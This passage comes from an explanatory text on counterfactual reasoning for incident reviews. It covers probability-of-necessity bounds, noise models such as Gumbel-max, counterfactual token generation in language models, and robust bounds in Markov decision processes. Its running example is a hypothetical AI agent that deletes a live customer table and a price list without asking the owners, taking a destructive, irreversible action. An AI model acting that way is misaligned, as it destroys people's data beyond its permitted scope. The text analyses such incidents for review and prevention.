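where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs without and with a check. Here it is 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from 0.05 to 0.61. The upper bound stays at 1, because the two rates add up to far less than 100%.

The interval for the probability of necessity itself is slightly narrower. The true value can't be near both bounds at once, so Zhang, Wang and Miao use a smaller margin at each end, here 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 0.10 to 1. To estimate the lower bound to within 0.05 either way, the company would need about 4,300 runs under each policy. Even then the range would be about 0.33 to 1, because more runs only make the estimate of the lower bound more precise.

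The standard error is unreliable when p and q are nearly equal, because the formula for the lower bound replaces negative values with 0. If both true rates were 30%, samples of 400 and 100 runs would give a positive lower bound about half the time, and the average lower bound would be roughly 0.07 instead of 0. Cheng and colleagues warn that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data, also fails in such cases, and they use a simulation method designed to handle them. Sorting runs into many small groups makes the problem worse, because chance differences within the groups can raise the combined lower bound.

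Zhang, Wang and Miao applied their intervals to a trial that compared gargling with licorice or sugar water to protect against a sore throat after intubation. They used the 233 of its 236 patients who had complete data, and asked how probable it was that a patient who had used sugar water and had a sore throat would have avoided it with licorice.

| Time of assessment | Estimated lower bound | 95% interval for the probability of necessity |
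|---|---|---|
| Half an hour after arrival in the recovery unit | 0.50 | 0.30 to 1 |
| An hour and a half after arrival | 0.73 | 0.58 to 1 |
| Four hours after removal of the breathing tube | 0.58 | 0.42 to 1 |

All three estimates are above one half, though the earliest is barely above it. Given sampling error, only the estimate at an hour and a half is clearly above one half. In simulations where monotonicity was false, the intervals that assumed it were narrower but almost never contained the true value, while the intervals that didn't assume it contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

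## How the noise model decides the answer

Given harm rates of 30% and 20%, the probability that an owner check would have saved the customer table could be anywhere between 0.33 and 1. Reviewers have to add a noise model to get a single number. Many noise models fit both rates perfectly, and together they cover the whole range.

### Three answers from the same two harm rates

Suppose that one random number between 0 and 1 represents all the luck in each task, and that without a check the agent destroys the table whenever the number is below 0.30, which gives the 30% harm rate. The table below shows three possibilities for what happens with a check, each with a 20% harm rate.

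| Noise model | With a check, the agent destroys the table if | Probability that the check would have saved this table | Tables lost because of the check, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise with monotonicity | the same number is below 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fresh draw | a new, unrelated number is below 0.20 | 0.80 | 14 |
| Most favourable pairing | the same number is above 0.80 | 1 | 20 |

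The agent destroyed the customer table, so the number in that run was below 0.30. With shared noise, the check would have saved the table if the number was between 0.20 and 0.30, which has probability 1/3. With a fresh draw, the old number is irrelevant, and the table would have survived with probability 0.80. In the most favourable pairing, the table is lost despite the check only when the number is above 0.80, so the check would certainly have saved it in this run.

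Most of the 0.80 probability of survival comes from the new draw rather than the check. If the company had kept the old policy and drawn the luck again, the table would have survived with probability 0.70, so the check adds only 10 percentage points. A reviewer who reports the 0.80 without the 0.70 credits the check with a result that a second attempt would probably have produced anyway.

Reviewers can sometimes argue for one noise model from the way the check fails. If an outdated ownership record misleads the agent and would also send its question to the wrong person, the same record causes the loss with or without the check, and shared noise is a reasonable description. If the check fails because an owner happens to be distracted, the failure probably has nothing to do with the agent's original mistake, and a fresh draw is a closer description. The most favourable pairing requires the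 check to fail only in tasks that would have gone well without it, and it is hard to explain why an owner check would fail that way.

### More than two outcomes

A command to a database can end in more ways than success and failure, and extra outcomes give the noise model more room to affect the answer. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four states and two actions:

| State | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative |
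|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The actual action led to state 2, and the reviewer wants to know which state the alternative would have led to. One way to generate an action's outcome is to lay the states end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the state where a random number falls.

With the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, state 2 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.50 under the actual action. State 2 occurred, so the number must have been in that range. Under the alternative action, state 1 is no longer possible, so state 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.50. Every number consistent with what happened therefore gives state 3.

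If states 3 and 4 swap places in the order, state 2 still occupies 0.25 to 0.50 under the actual action. But under the alternative, state 4 now occupies 0.25 to 0.75, so the counterfactual outcome is state 4. The swap doesn't change any state's probability under either action, so no one could distinguish the two orders using logs or experiments.

Suppose state 2 is a deleted table, state 3 is a deleted table whose backup is also gone, and state 4 is an intact table. Then the order of a list inside the model determines whether the alternative would have made the incident worse or prevented it.

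### The Gumbel-max model

The first order gives an odd result. The alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before, yet it turns state 2 into state 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules this out, which they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

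pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ

State i could have become state j only if the alternative multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. State 2 could therefore have become state 4 but not state 3.

They then give a noise model that always satisfies this condition, the Gumbel-max model. It generates an outcome in three steps:

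1. For each possible outcome, draw a random value g from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can do this by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u).
2. Add each g to the logarithm of that outcome's probability.
3. Pick the outcome with the highest total.

Over many draws, each outcome comes up in proportion to its probability. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the values of g and replaces the probabilities. Since nobody observed the values of g, the analyst draws many sets of them and discards every set that would not have produced the actual outcome. A faster method draws the winning total first and then draws the other totals from the values below it.

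For the customer table, take one set in which g is 1.50 for "lost" and 0.40 for "kept":

| | Lost | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | log 0.30 + 1.50 = 0.30 | log 0.70 + 0.40 = 0.04 | Lost |
| Check | log 0.20 + 1.50 = −0.11 | log 0.80 + 0.40 = 0.18 | Kept |

The check saves the table in this set. It does so in one third of all the sets that lead to a loss without a check, so the answer is 0.33.

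The Gumbel-max model gives the same answer as monotonicity, 0.33, and must do so for any yes-or-no outcome. The check raises the probability of "kept" from 0.70 to 0.80, which lowers the probability of "lost" because there are only two outcomes. Stability therefore forbids any run from switching from "kept" to "lost". This is monotonicity, as Oberst and Sontag prove in general. A Gumbel-max calculation therefore can't independently confirm a 0.33 that a review reached by assuming monotonicity, because both results rest on the same assumption.

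With more outcomes, stability and the Gumbel-max model are no longer equivalent. The noise models give these probabilities for what state 2 would have become in the four-state example:

| Noise model | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Fresh draw | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

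The second line order also satisfies stability for these two actions, but it gives state 4 a probability of 1, while Gumbel-max gives it 0.23. Stability alone allows any probability from 0 to 1 for state 4, so a reviewer who finds stability convincing still needs a separate reason to use Gumbel noise.

### A stable answer that looks wrong

Some researchers also doubt that Gumbel-max gives sensible answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a system with three states, 0, 1 and 2. From state 0, it moves to state 1 with probability 0.4, and stays in state 0 or moves to state 2 with probability 0.3 each. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. In one observed step, the system moved from state 0 to state 1. Where would it have gone at that step, with the same noise, if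 it had started in state 1?

The ordinary probability of reaching state 2 from there is 0.60. Gumbel-max raises it to 0.65. If the analyst assumes nothing about the noise, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

The increase to 0.65 is a by-product of the calculation. State 1 won in the real run, which makes very large values of g for states 0 and 2 unlikely. With the most extreme luck gone, the more probable of the two states wins more often. Lally and colleagues object that the system could have moved to state 2 in the real run and didn't, so this shouldn't make state 2 more likely in the counterfactual one. They add two conditions, which they also call monotonicity, although the word has a different meaning from the one used so far:

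- Observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual run than its ordinary probability there.
- If an outcome was possible but didn't occur, this can't make it more likely in the counterfactual run than its ordinary probability there.

These conditions give the example a single answer. States 0 and 2 were both possible and neither occurred, so their counterfactual probabilities can't exceed 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must equal those limits. Lally and colleagues also derive formulas for the bounds at each step, which make the method practical for longer runs.

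Without stability, the two conditions put the customer table's chance of surviving with a check between 0.33 and 0.80. The table could have survived without a check and didn't, so its chance with one can't be higher than the usual 0.80. This rules out the most favourable pairing and makes the fresh draw the upper limit. The conditions are plausible but, like stability, can't be tested with data. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar criticism by Haugh and Singal, who found cases where stability permits the kind of counterfactual it was meant to exclude. Haugh and Singal want analysts to use knowledge of the subject to justify stability separately for each application.

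### Treating chance as a new draw

Shared noise, line orders and Gumbel-max all assume that a hidden value determines what would have happened. Pearl takes this view and regards the noise as real details that nobody recorded. For the owner check, those details might include who was on duty and how carefully that person reads messages.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that Pearl's account assumes too much. If a patient received no treatment and didn't recover, then on Pearl's account there is a fact about whether the patient would have recovered with treatment, even if nobody can find it out. Beckers would allow that both outcomes were possible with treatment. The statistician Philip Dawid goes further and considers such counterfactuals meaningless when nothing real corresponds to the hidden value, so he would decline to give a number.

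Beckers does give a number. If a model includes every cause of the outcome, the real run reveals nothing about how the remaining chance would have fallen under another action. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, works through the case of one yes-or-no action and one yes-or-no outcome. If q is the harm rate under the alternative, the probability that the alternative would have prevented the harm is

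PN = 1 − q

which is 0.80 for the customer table. No further assumption about the noise is necessary, so the harm rate under the alternative identifies the answer. On this account, the counterfactual in which nothing changes still ends in the loss of the table, because the action taken keeps its actual result. The 0.70 is a forecast for another attempt under the old policy and doesn't describe this run.

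Beckers argues that this view can hold even in a deterministic world, because chance can appear when a model describes a deterministic system in coarser terms. Suppose that X takes whole values from 1 to 100 and that Y always equals X. A model that records only whether X is above 40 can't predict Y exactly. The missing detail is the exact value of X, but the model can't add it as a separate cause, because nobody could set X to 70 while keeping it at 40 or below. Many everyday variables are coarse in this way, including "the owner replied carelessly". The argument shows that hidden values aren't always available, but not that they are missing in a particular incident, and reviewers can often find a further cause by looking.

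A further cause would change the result. Suppose that half of the tasks involve busy tables and that nobody recorded which:

| | Harm rate without a check | Harm rate with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Busy tables | 50% | 40% |
| Quiet tables | 10% | 0% |
| All tasks | 30% | 20% |

Of every 30 harmful runs without a check, 25 involve busy tables. If chance is a fresh draw within each kind of task, the check would have saved 60% of those 25 and all of the other 5. That is 20 out of 30, so the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.67. It falls because the loss is evidence that the table was busy, and checks work less well for busy tables. A reviewer who uses 1 − q therefore assumes that no such factor exists, which is a strong assumption about a process that involves people.

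If the hidden factor also influences whether the agent checks, it is a latent confounder, and reviewers can no longer determine even the two harm rates from the logs. An experiment can recover the rates, but Watson and Beckers proved that allowing irreducible chance doesn't narrow the range of 0.33 to 1. This is because a model with irreducible chance may contain a hidden factor that determines every outcome, so it can reproduce any of Pearl's models. Conversely, one of Pearl's models can represent each chance event as a hidden value.

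The newer view allows restrictions that wouldn't make sense if hidden values determined every outcome. For example, the margin condition of Watson and Beckers requires that no hidden circumstance makes either outcome certain or nearly certain. If reviewers can argue that the risk of losing the table is between 5% and 95% in every circumstance, with or without a check, the range narrows from 0.33–1 to about 0.48–0.93. This assumption might be easier to defend than a complete list of causes, but a single circumstance that guarantees a loss, such as an ownership record that always sends the question to a closed account, would violate it.

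### Recording the agent's own luck

Token sampling is an unusually easy source of chance to observe in a language-model agent. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and code called the sampler picks one. The sampler uses numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. Anyone who has the generator's internal state can reproduce those numbers exactly. For this part of the run, reviewers can take the noise model from the code, which specifies how the sampler turns probabilities and random numbers into a token.

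Chatzi and colleagues built a sampler for this purpose that uses the Gumbel-max model. It works as follows:

1. While the model writes the original text, the program saves the state of the generator at every token. This takes far less memory than saving a Gumbel value for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The analyst changes the prompt or one of the tokens and keeps everything before the change.
3. At each later position, the program restores the saved state for that position and recreates the original Gumbel values. It adds them to the logarithms of the model's new probabilities and picks the token with the highest total.

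Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a short story by Llama 3, an open model, about a Captain Lyra who finds a magical island and loses everyone dear to her. They changed the captain's name to Maeve and had the model continue the story with the same noise. The next lines were almost identical, but then the story diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Only the name change and its effects on the model's later probabilities caused the new ending. This matters to reviewers because it shows that a trivial edit to a prompt can reverse an outcome even when the noise is the same.

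They also tested two models on 2,000 questions, changing a word in each answer and regenerating the rest. Text that reused the original noise stayed closer to the original than text with new noise. On Llama 3, they also replaced Gumbel-max with a sampler that lays the tokens along a line in a fixed order, as in the four-state example. Text that reused the noise was still closer to the original than text with new noise, but not as close as with Gumbel-max. Any given token is equally likely under both samplers, so a user of the model couldn't tell which one was running.

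Many deployed systems also restrict the sampler to a shortlist of likely tokens (top-k or top-p sampling). Chatzi and colleagues point out that this removes the guarantee of stability, although in their tests the text still stayed closer to the original. Reviewers who want to treat the noise model as a fact about the software also need to know these settings.

### Why the same seed is not enough

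A simpler idea is to rerun the agent with the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator. This fails when the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens they originally picked. Suppose the analyst changes token 10 of a 50-token answer. The first 10 tokens become part of the input, so the model starts writing at token 11. But the generator starts again from its first number, which originally picked token 1, so every token from 11 onward gets a random number that was first used at a different position.

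Saving the state at each position solves that problem but not a related one. If an owner check makes the agent write a 60-token question first, the noise that originally helped to pick the word "delete" now applies to a word in the middle of the question, and the decision about the table gets noise from a different position. The program has reused the noise position by position, as designed, but it's no longer clear that the agent had "the same luck" when it decided. Reviewers could line up the noise by decision instead of by token, but that would be a new convention and might give a different answer.

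### Inferring the noise from finished text

Most companies don't save the generator's state. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to infer plausible noise afterwards from the text and the model's scores. At each position, their method draws a total for the token that appeared, then draws totals for all other tokens, each constrained to be lower. Subtracting the model's original scores from these totals leaves noise values that would have produced the text. The analyst then runs the changed model with that noise, and uses new noise for any text beyond the original's length.

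Many sets of noise values fit the same text, so the analyst should repeat the procedure to sample from the distribution of counterfactual texts. In one experiment, researchers edited the model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris and used the edited model to regenerate them with the inferred noise. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome and 45% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, which the researchers attribute partly to small differences in wording that build up as the model writes. The same drift could affect counterfactuals in the customer table case, because an agent's run may contain thousands of tokens between the departure point and the deletion.

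The method needs the model's scores, which a provider may not supply. It also assumes a Gumbel-max sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have to specify the sampling mechanism because they can't infer it from the outputs. They justify choosing Gumbel-max by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making. If the real agent used a different sampler, the inferred noise played no part in the incident, and the result again depends on an assumption.

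### Should a review hold the agent's luck fixed?

Even if a company has recorded everything about the sampler, reviewers might reasonably decide not to use it.

The main argument for holding luck fixed is that a same-run claim is about the run that actually happened. *Counterfactual World Models* describes the purpose as telling a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose the agent's prompt made it ask the owner 99 times out of 100, but on the day of the incident the sampler picked the one option in 100 where it didn't ask. A customer who lost data might want to know whether a stricter prompt would have helped on that draw, which the success rate over other draws doesn't show. Reusing the noise also removes some of the random variation between two policies, so comparing them can take fewer runs.

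Beckers disagrees with both groups in a direct reply, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If a reader interprets a language model literally, as a deterministic program that includes its random number generator, then replacing its sampler with a Gumbel-max sampler changes the thing under study. But its designers intend it as a device that draws tokens at random, and on that reading the generator is an implementation detail. Beckers prefers the intended reading, which lets a reviewer simply run the model again on the changed prompt. Anyone with access to the model can do that, even if the provider keeps the sampler secret.

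Beckers also objects that Gumbel-max favours outcomes close to the real one. That helps a writer who wants to change one word and keep the rest of a story, but it is a disadvantage in an explanation, which aims to find a small change in the input that would have made a large difference. In an incident review, Gumbel-max favours the conclusion that the harm would have happened anyway. An operator who wants to avoid paying compensation would choose the model that gives 0.33, and the customers' lawyers would choose the one that gives 0.80.

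A further objection involves the two samplers that Chatzi and colleagues compared. Two companies' agents could behave identically in every measurable way, even if one sampler lays tokens along a line and the other uses Gumbel-max. After identical incidents, a counterfactual with "the same luck" could save one company's table and not the other's. It's hard to see why only one company's customers should then receive compensation. A coin toss that settles a bet is equally arbitrary, but the coin really landed, whereas the order of a sampler's vocabulary affects only which token would have come up with other probabilities.

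The objections to holding luck fixed are decisive for prevention and diagnosis, because future runs will have different random draws and the engineers want a policy that works for most of them. Blame and compensation are harder because they concern this run, so fixed luck is at least relevant. But the result is only credible if the company chose the sampler and started saving the generator's state before the incident, and if the original and alternative texts still line up when the agent reaches the decision that matters. Without those records, reviewers would be choosing a noise model after learning whom each one favours.

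### Chance outside the model

A record of the sampler's noise covers only the agent's own choices. Reviewers might use it to establish that, with the check in place, the agent would have sent a question to the table's owner. But they would have no record of the owner's answer, because the agent never sent the question. They would also have no record of whether another application would have held a lock on the table, or whether a network request would have timed out. On shared servers, the model's token probabilities can also vary between runs.

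Suppose the replayed agent does ask, and owners wrongly approve one such deletion in ten. If the owner's answer is independent of everything else in the run, the table would have survived with probability 0.90. If an outdated record misled the agent and would have misled the owner too, the probability is lower. So even after the sampler's noise is fixed, the result still depends on what we assume about the owner's errors.

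The company might try to fill this gap by training a simulator on thousands of logged tool results and owners' replies until it predicts them as well as possible, then using it to estimate what would have happened. Such a simulator is a world model, and the central proofs in *Counterfactual World Models* concern the limits of these models. The simplest case resembles the coin whose result an owner check might keep or reverse. A hidden number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under one action, the outcome is U. Under the other, it is U in one version of the world and 1 − U in a second version. Each action's outcomes have the same distribution in both versions, so a perfect predictor of one version also predicts the other perfectly. But after an outcome of 0.9, the other action would have given 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

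A more sophisticated simulator might infer the hidden noise from what happened and reuse it under the other action, as in Pearl's three steps. The paper contains a proof that this doesn't help by itself. Training on real events determines how often each noise value occurs under each action, but not which value under one action corresponds to which value under another. Relabeling the noise separately for each action would give a simulator that fits the data equally well but produces different counterfactuals. More data and a larger model would not help, because the training data never include the outcomes of both actions for the same event.

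If logged outcomes vary much more under one action than under the other, the same disturbance can't be adding the same amount to both, so reusing the leftover error would be unsafe. Equal variation doesn't show that reusing it is safe, because the disturbance could add U under one action and 1 − U under the other, and these vary equally.

Extra knowledge about the system can justify a particular noise model. For the boat in a current, the engine and the water push separately, and their effects nearly add up over a short time, so reusing the leftover error works well. On four simulated physical systems, predictions using this method explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38% to 46% without it. When the task was to find the action that would have reached a goal, the method succeeded in 35% to 69% of events. A planner with perfect knowledge of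 the simulator, but no knowledge of what had happened in the event, succeeded in 14% to 23%.

These gains depend on smooth motion, and the method can fail at sudden changes such as collisions. Deleting a table and an owner's decision to approve the deletion are both sudden changes. Paired outcomes would also supply the link, but the company could collect them only in a test environment where it can try both actions with the same random events, including the owner's reply.

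## Following the counterfactual through many steps

The calculations so far have dealt with one chance event at a time. A real run contains many, and a different early action changes the situations the agent meets later. To find out whether an owner check would have saved the customer table, reviewers may have to work through the owner's reply, the agent's next command and the database's response. Each step has its own noise, and the choice of noise model matters more with every step.

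### Two errors, either of which is enough

Suppose the agent deleted two live tables in the same run, the customer table and the price list, and the company's web shop goes down if either is missing. For each table, the harm rate is 30% without an owner check and 20% with one. The check would have prevented the outage only if it had saved both tables.

For each table alone, the probability that the check would have saved it is between 1/3 and 1. If the luck that decided one deletion was independent of the luck that decided the other, reviewers can multiply the two probabilities, so the answer for the outage is between 1/9 and 1. Two of the earlier noise models give these results:

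| Tables lost in the run | Monotonicity | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.33 |

With two tables, the check would probably have prevented the outage if chance is a fresh draw, but probably not if monotonicity holds. The probability of prevention under a fresh draw is 2.4 times the probability under monotonicity for one table, and about 80 times for five.

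If the two pieces of luck are not independent, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that one outdated ownership record covers both tables and makes the agent delete both in 20 tasks out of 100, with or without a check. Without the check, the agent also deletes only the customer table in 10 other tasks and only the price list in another 10. The check prevents all 20 of these single losses. Each table is still deleted in 30% of tasks without the check and 20% with it. But the agent deletes both tables only in the tasks where the check makes no difference, so the check would never have prevented an outage like this one. Reviewers can reduce the problem by grouping runs by the state of the ownership record, because the remaining luck is then more likely to be independent.

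### A counterfactual version of the process

To follow longer runs, researchers usually describe the system as a Markov decision process. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a starting state, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. In causal form, each step is

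sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

where uₜ is the noise at step t, independent of the noise at every other step.

A counterfactual Markov decision process is a copy of this system adjusted to one observed path. It has the same states, actions and rewards and begins where the real run began. Its transition probabilities are different at every step:

P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) = the probability that action a in state s would have led to s′ at step t, given that aₜ in state sₜ actually led to sₜ₊₁

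By step 5 the imagined run may be in a different state from the real one, but it still gets the noise that the real run had at step 5. Once reviewers have the counterfactual transition probabilities, they can calculate how the run would have ended under any policy. But the ordinary transition probabilities don't determine the counterfactual ones.

### The earlier practice of using one noise model

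Oberst and Sontag avoided this difficulty by assuming the Gumbel-max model. They wanted to help doctors choose which patient histories to review before a hospital adopts a new treatment policy. They tested the idea on a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A simulated patient has four vital signs and can receive three treatments. The patient dies if three vital signs are out of range at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped.

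The researchers simulated 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy. They deleted the glucose readings and the record of who had diabetes, estimated transition probabilities from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on those estimates. The new policy was worse than the old one, as they had intended, but it scored better under both importance weighting and a simulation that used the estimated probabilities.

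For each patient, Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual histories under the new policy and took the most common outcome. About 10% of the 1,000 patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag compared the model's prediction for one of these patients with the full record, which included glucose. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose data.

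The method picked out histories worth a doctor's review, but a reviewer who had reported those 100 deaths as avoidable would have been wrong. Oberst and Sontag didn't test whether a different noise model would have picked out the same patients, but they suggested doing so as follow-up work. That test would not have exposed the glucose problem, because the error was in the transition probabilities, which every noise model has to reproduce.

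### Bounds over every noise model

Lally and colleagues instead calculate the range of answers across all noise models that fit the transition probabilities. Each value of the noise is equivalent to a table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 16⁶⁴ such tables, or about 10⁷⁷. A noise model gives each table a probability, and no computer can search through that many probabilities directly.

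Lally and colleagues prove that the search isn't necessary. The exact range for a single step depends only on the transition probabilities of the real state and action and on those of the imagined state and action. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and r the ordinary probability of the outcome that the reviewer is asking about. There are three cases:

- **The imagined state and action are the real ones.** The outcome is the real outcome, with probability 1.
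- **The possible outcomes are disjoint**, meaning that no next state is possible in both situations. The counterfactual probability is then between max(0, (r − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, r/p).
- **The possible outcomes overlap.** The same range applies if the analyst assumes nothing more, but two further conditions can narrow it.

The formula for disjoint outcomes shows why rare events are hard to reason about. If r is 0.6, the range is 0.56 to 0.67 when the real outcome had a probability of 0.9, but 0 to 1 when it had a probability of 0.3. Observing a likely outcome hardly changes the forecast, because nearly any luck would have produced it. An unlikely outcome means that the luck was unusual, but we don't know in what way.

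The two conditions are counterfactual stability and Lally and colleagues' version of monotonicity, which prevents an outcome that was possible but didn't occur from becoming more likely than usual. Unlike monotonicity for two outcomes, their version allows for losses caused by the owner check. The formulas still give 0.33 to 0.80 for the customer table because they apply stability only to the outcome that occurred.

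In the paper's small example of how the conditions work, the system is in state 0 and can take action a₀ or a₁. In the real run, it took a₀ and stayed in state 0.

| Next state | Reward there | Ordinary probability, a₀ | Ordinary probability, a₁ | In this run, a₀ | In this run, a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.82 |

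Switching to a₁ multiplies the probabilities of states 0, 1 and 2 by 0.8, 0.2 and 2.05. Stability allows a change only to a state with a larger factor than state 0, which rules out state 1. Monotonicity limits state 2 to at most its ordinary probability of 0.82, so state 0 has a probability of at least 0.18. Without these two conditions, the counterfactual probabilities under a₁ could range from 0 to 0.80 for state 0 and from 0 to 1 for states 1 and 2.

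In general, a₀ is the better action because its average reward in the next state is 1.40, compared with 1.02 for a₁. In this run, a₀ led to a reward of 0, while a₁ would have given at least 0.20 on average. Choosing a₀ was still not a mistake, because an action that would have turned out better in one run can be the worse choice for future runs.

### Choosing actions for the worst case

With a range for every transition, analysts can look for the policy with the best worst case. The calculation starts at the last step and goes backwards:

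V(s) = max over actions a of the lowest value of [R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

where R is the reward and the lowest value is over all probabilities within the bounds. Whatever the true noise model is, the resulting policy does at least as well on average as V for the starting state, provided that the transition probabilities and the two conditions are correct.

The formula optimizes the actions for the luck of this particular run, which the agent couldn't have known, so it isn't quite what an incident review needs. Reviewers asking about an owner check should fix the actions to those the check would have produced, and calculate only the worst and best results.

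Lally and colleagues compared their policies with policies based on the Gumbel-max model. In their grid world, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal worth 100 points and tries to avoid a square that loses it 100, with smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other, and otherwise in a random direction. They also used a version of the sepsis simulator in which death subtracts 1,000 points and discharge adds 1,000. In the table, the widths are averages over 20 observed paths and the worst cases over 100.

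| Environment | Average width of the bounds | Worst case, policy from the bounds | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, 0.4 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

The method selects the policy from the bounds for its worst case, so that policy can't do worse in this comparison. The size of the gap is more informative. In the sepsis simulator, a policy that looks best under Gumbel-max noise can do very badly under another noise model that fits the same probabilities.

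The cautious policy can do worse on average than the Gumbel-max policy. It did so across 200 sampled models for one sepsis patient who died, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. In the less predictable grid, the cautious policy often repeated the observed actions because it couldn't guarantee anything better. Reviewers of an unpredictable system can expect to find fairly often that no different action was guaranteed to help.

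Dropping the two extra conditions widened the bounds only slightly. The average width rose from 0.08 to 0.10 in the first grid and from 0.55 to 0.65 in the second, and stayed at 0.14 for sepsis. A reviewer who doubts the conditions can therefore often do without them.

### When the transition rates are estimates

These bounds treat the transition probabilities as known, but a company has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method by putting a confidence interval around each transition probability. The resulting counterfactual bounds hold for every set of probabilities inside the intervals and every noise model that fits those probabilities. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds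 contain the true answers with at least 90% confidence.

For the customer table, 120 losses in 400 runs and 20 losses in 100 runs give 95% intervals of about 26% to 35% and 13% to 29%. The extended formulas then widen the range from 0.33–0.80 to 0–0.87. The lower end is 0 because the intervals overlap, so the check may make no difference. The wider range is cautious because the formulas use the least favourable value of each rate separately.

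More data help only up to a point. In the more predictable grid, Lally and colleagues took a policy whose true average reward is 333 and calculated bounds on its counterfactual reward from different amounts of data:

| Simulated runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
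| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

With a million runs, the gap shrinks from 215 points to 148. Even with exact probabilities, it would be 138 points, entirely because the noise model is unknown.

### The fewest actions to change

Lally and colleagues also use the bounds to search for what they call a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. The analyst sets a target for the total reward, and the method finds the fewest changed actions that would have reached it on average under every combination of probabilities and noise model that fits the data. It repeats the backward calculation with a counter for the changes still available, allowing no changes at first, then one, then two, until the worst case meets the target.

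In the web shop example, changing one deletion would not be enough, because the shop needs both tables. Lally and colleagues found something similar on a grid path that ended in the dangerous square. With one action changed, the agent turns back towards the start, and most imagined runs avoid the danger but none reaches the goal. With two changed, more than 60% reach the goal. The number of actions "responsible" for a failure therefore depends on whether reviewers ask what would have avoided the disaster or what would have completed the task.

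The method usually needed about as many changes with probabilities estimated from 100,000 runs as with exact ones. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, particularly in the predictable grid and in a simulation of two aircraft avoiding a collision. An engineer who relied on it might name a single action as decisive when changing that action would not have been enough under other noise models.

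The guarantee is about averages, so an intervention that meets the target in every compatible model may still fail in some of the imagined runs. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that this run would have ended well. Reviewers who want to say something about this run can define the reward as 1 if the table survives and 0 if it is lost. The worst-case average is then a lower bound on the probability that the table would have survived.

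### When the log stops mattering

The further an imagined run moves from the real one, the less the log may reveal about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, give a test for the point at which it reveals nothing. At step t, let the real run be in state sₜ with action aₜ, and the imagined run in state s̃ₜ with action ãₜ. The observed path influences the imagined one at that step if and only if at least one next state s′ is possible in both:

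P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) > 0 and P(s′ | s̃ₜ, ãₜ) > 0

If there is no such state, the Gumbel-max model gives each outcome its ordinary probability, because it has a separate noise value for every possible outcome and the real run provides evidence only about the values for outcomes that could have occurred in it. From then on, the "counterfactual" is a forecast that would be the same for any run that reached that state.

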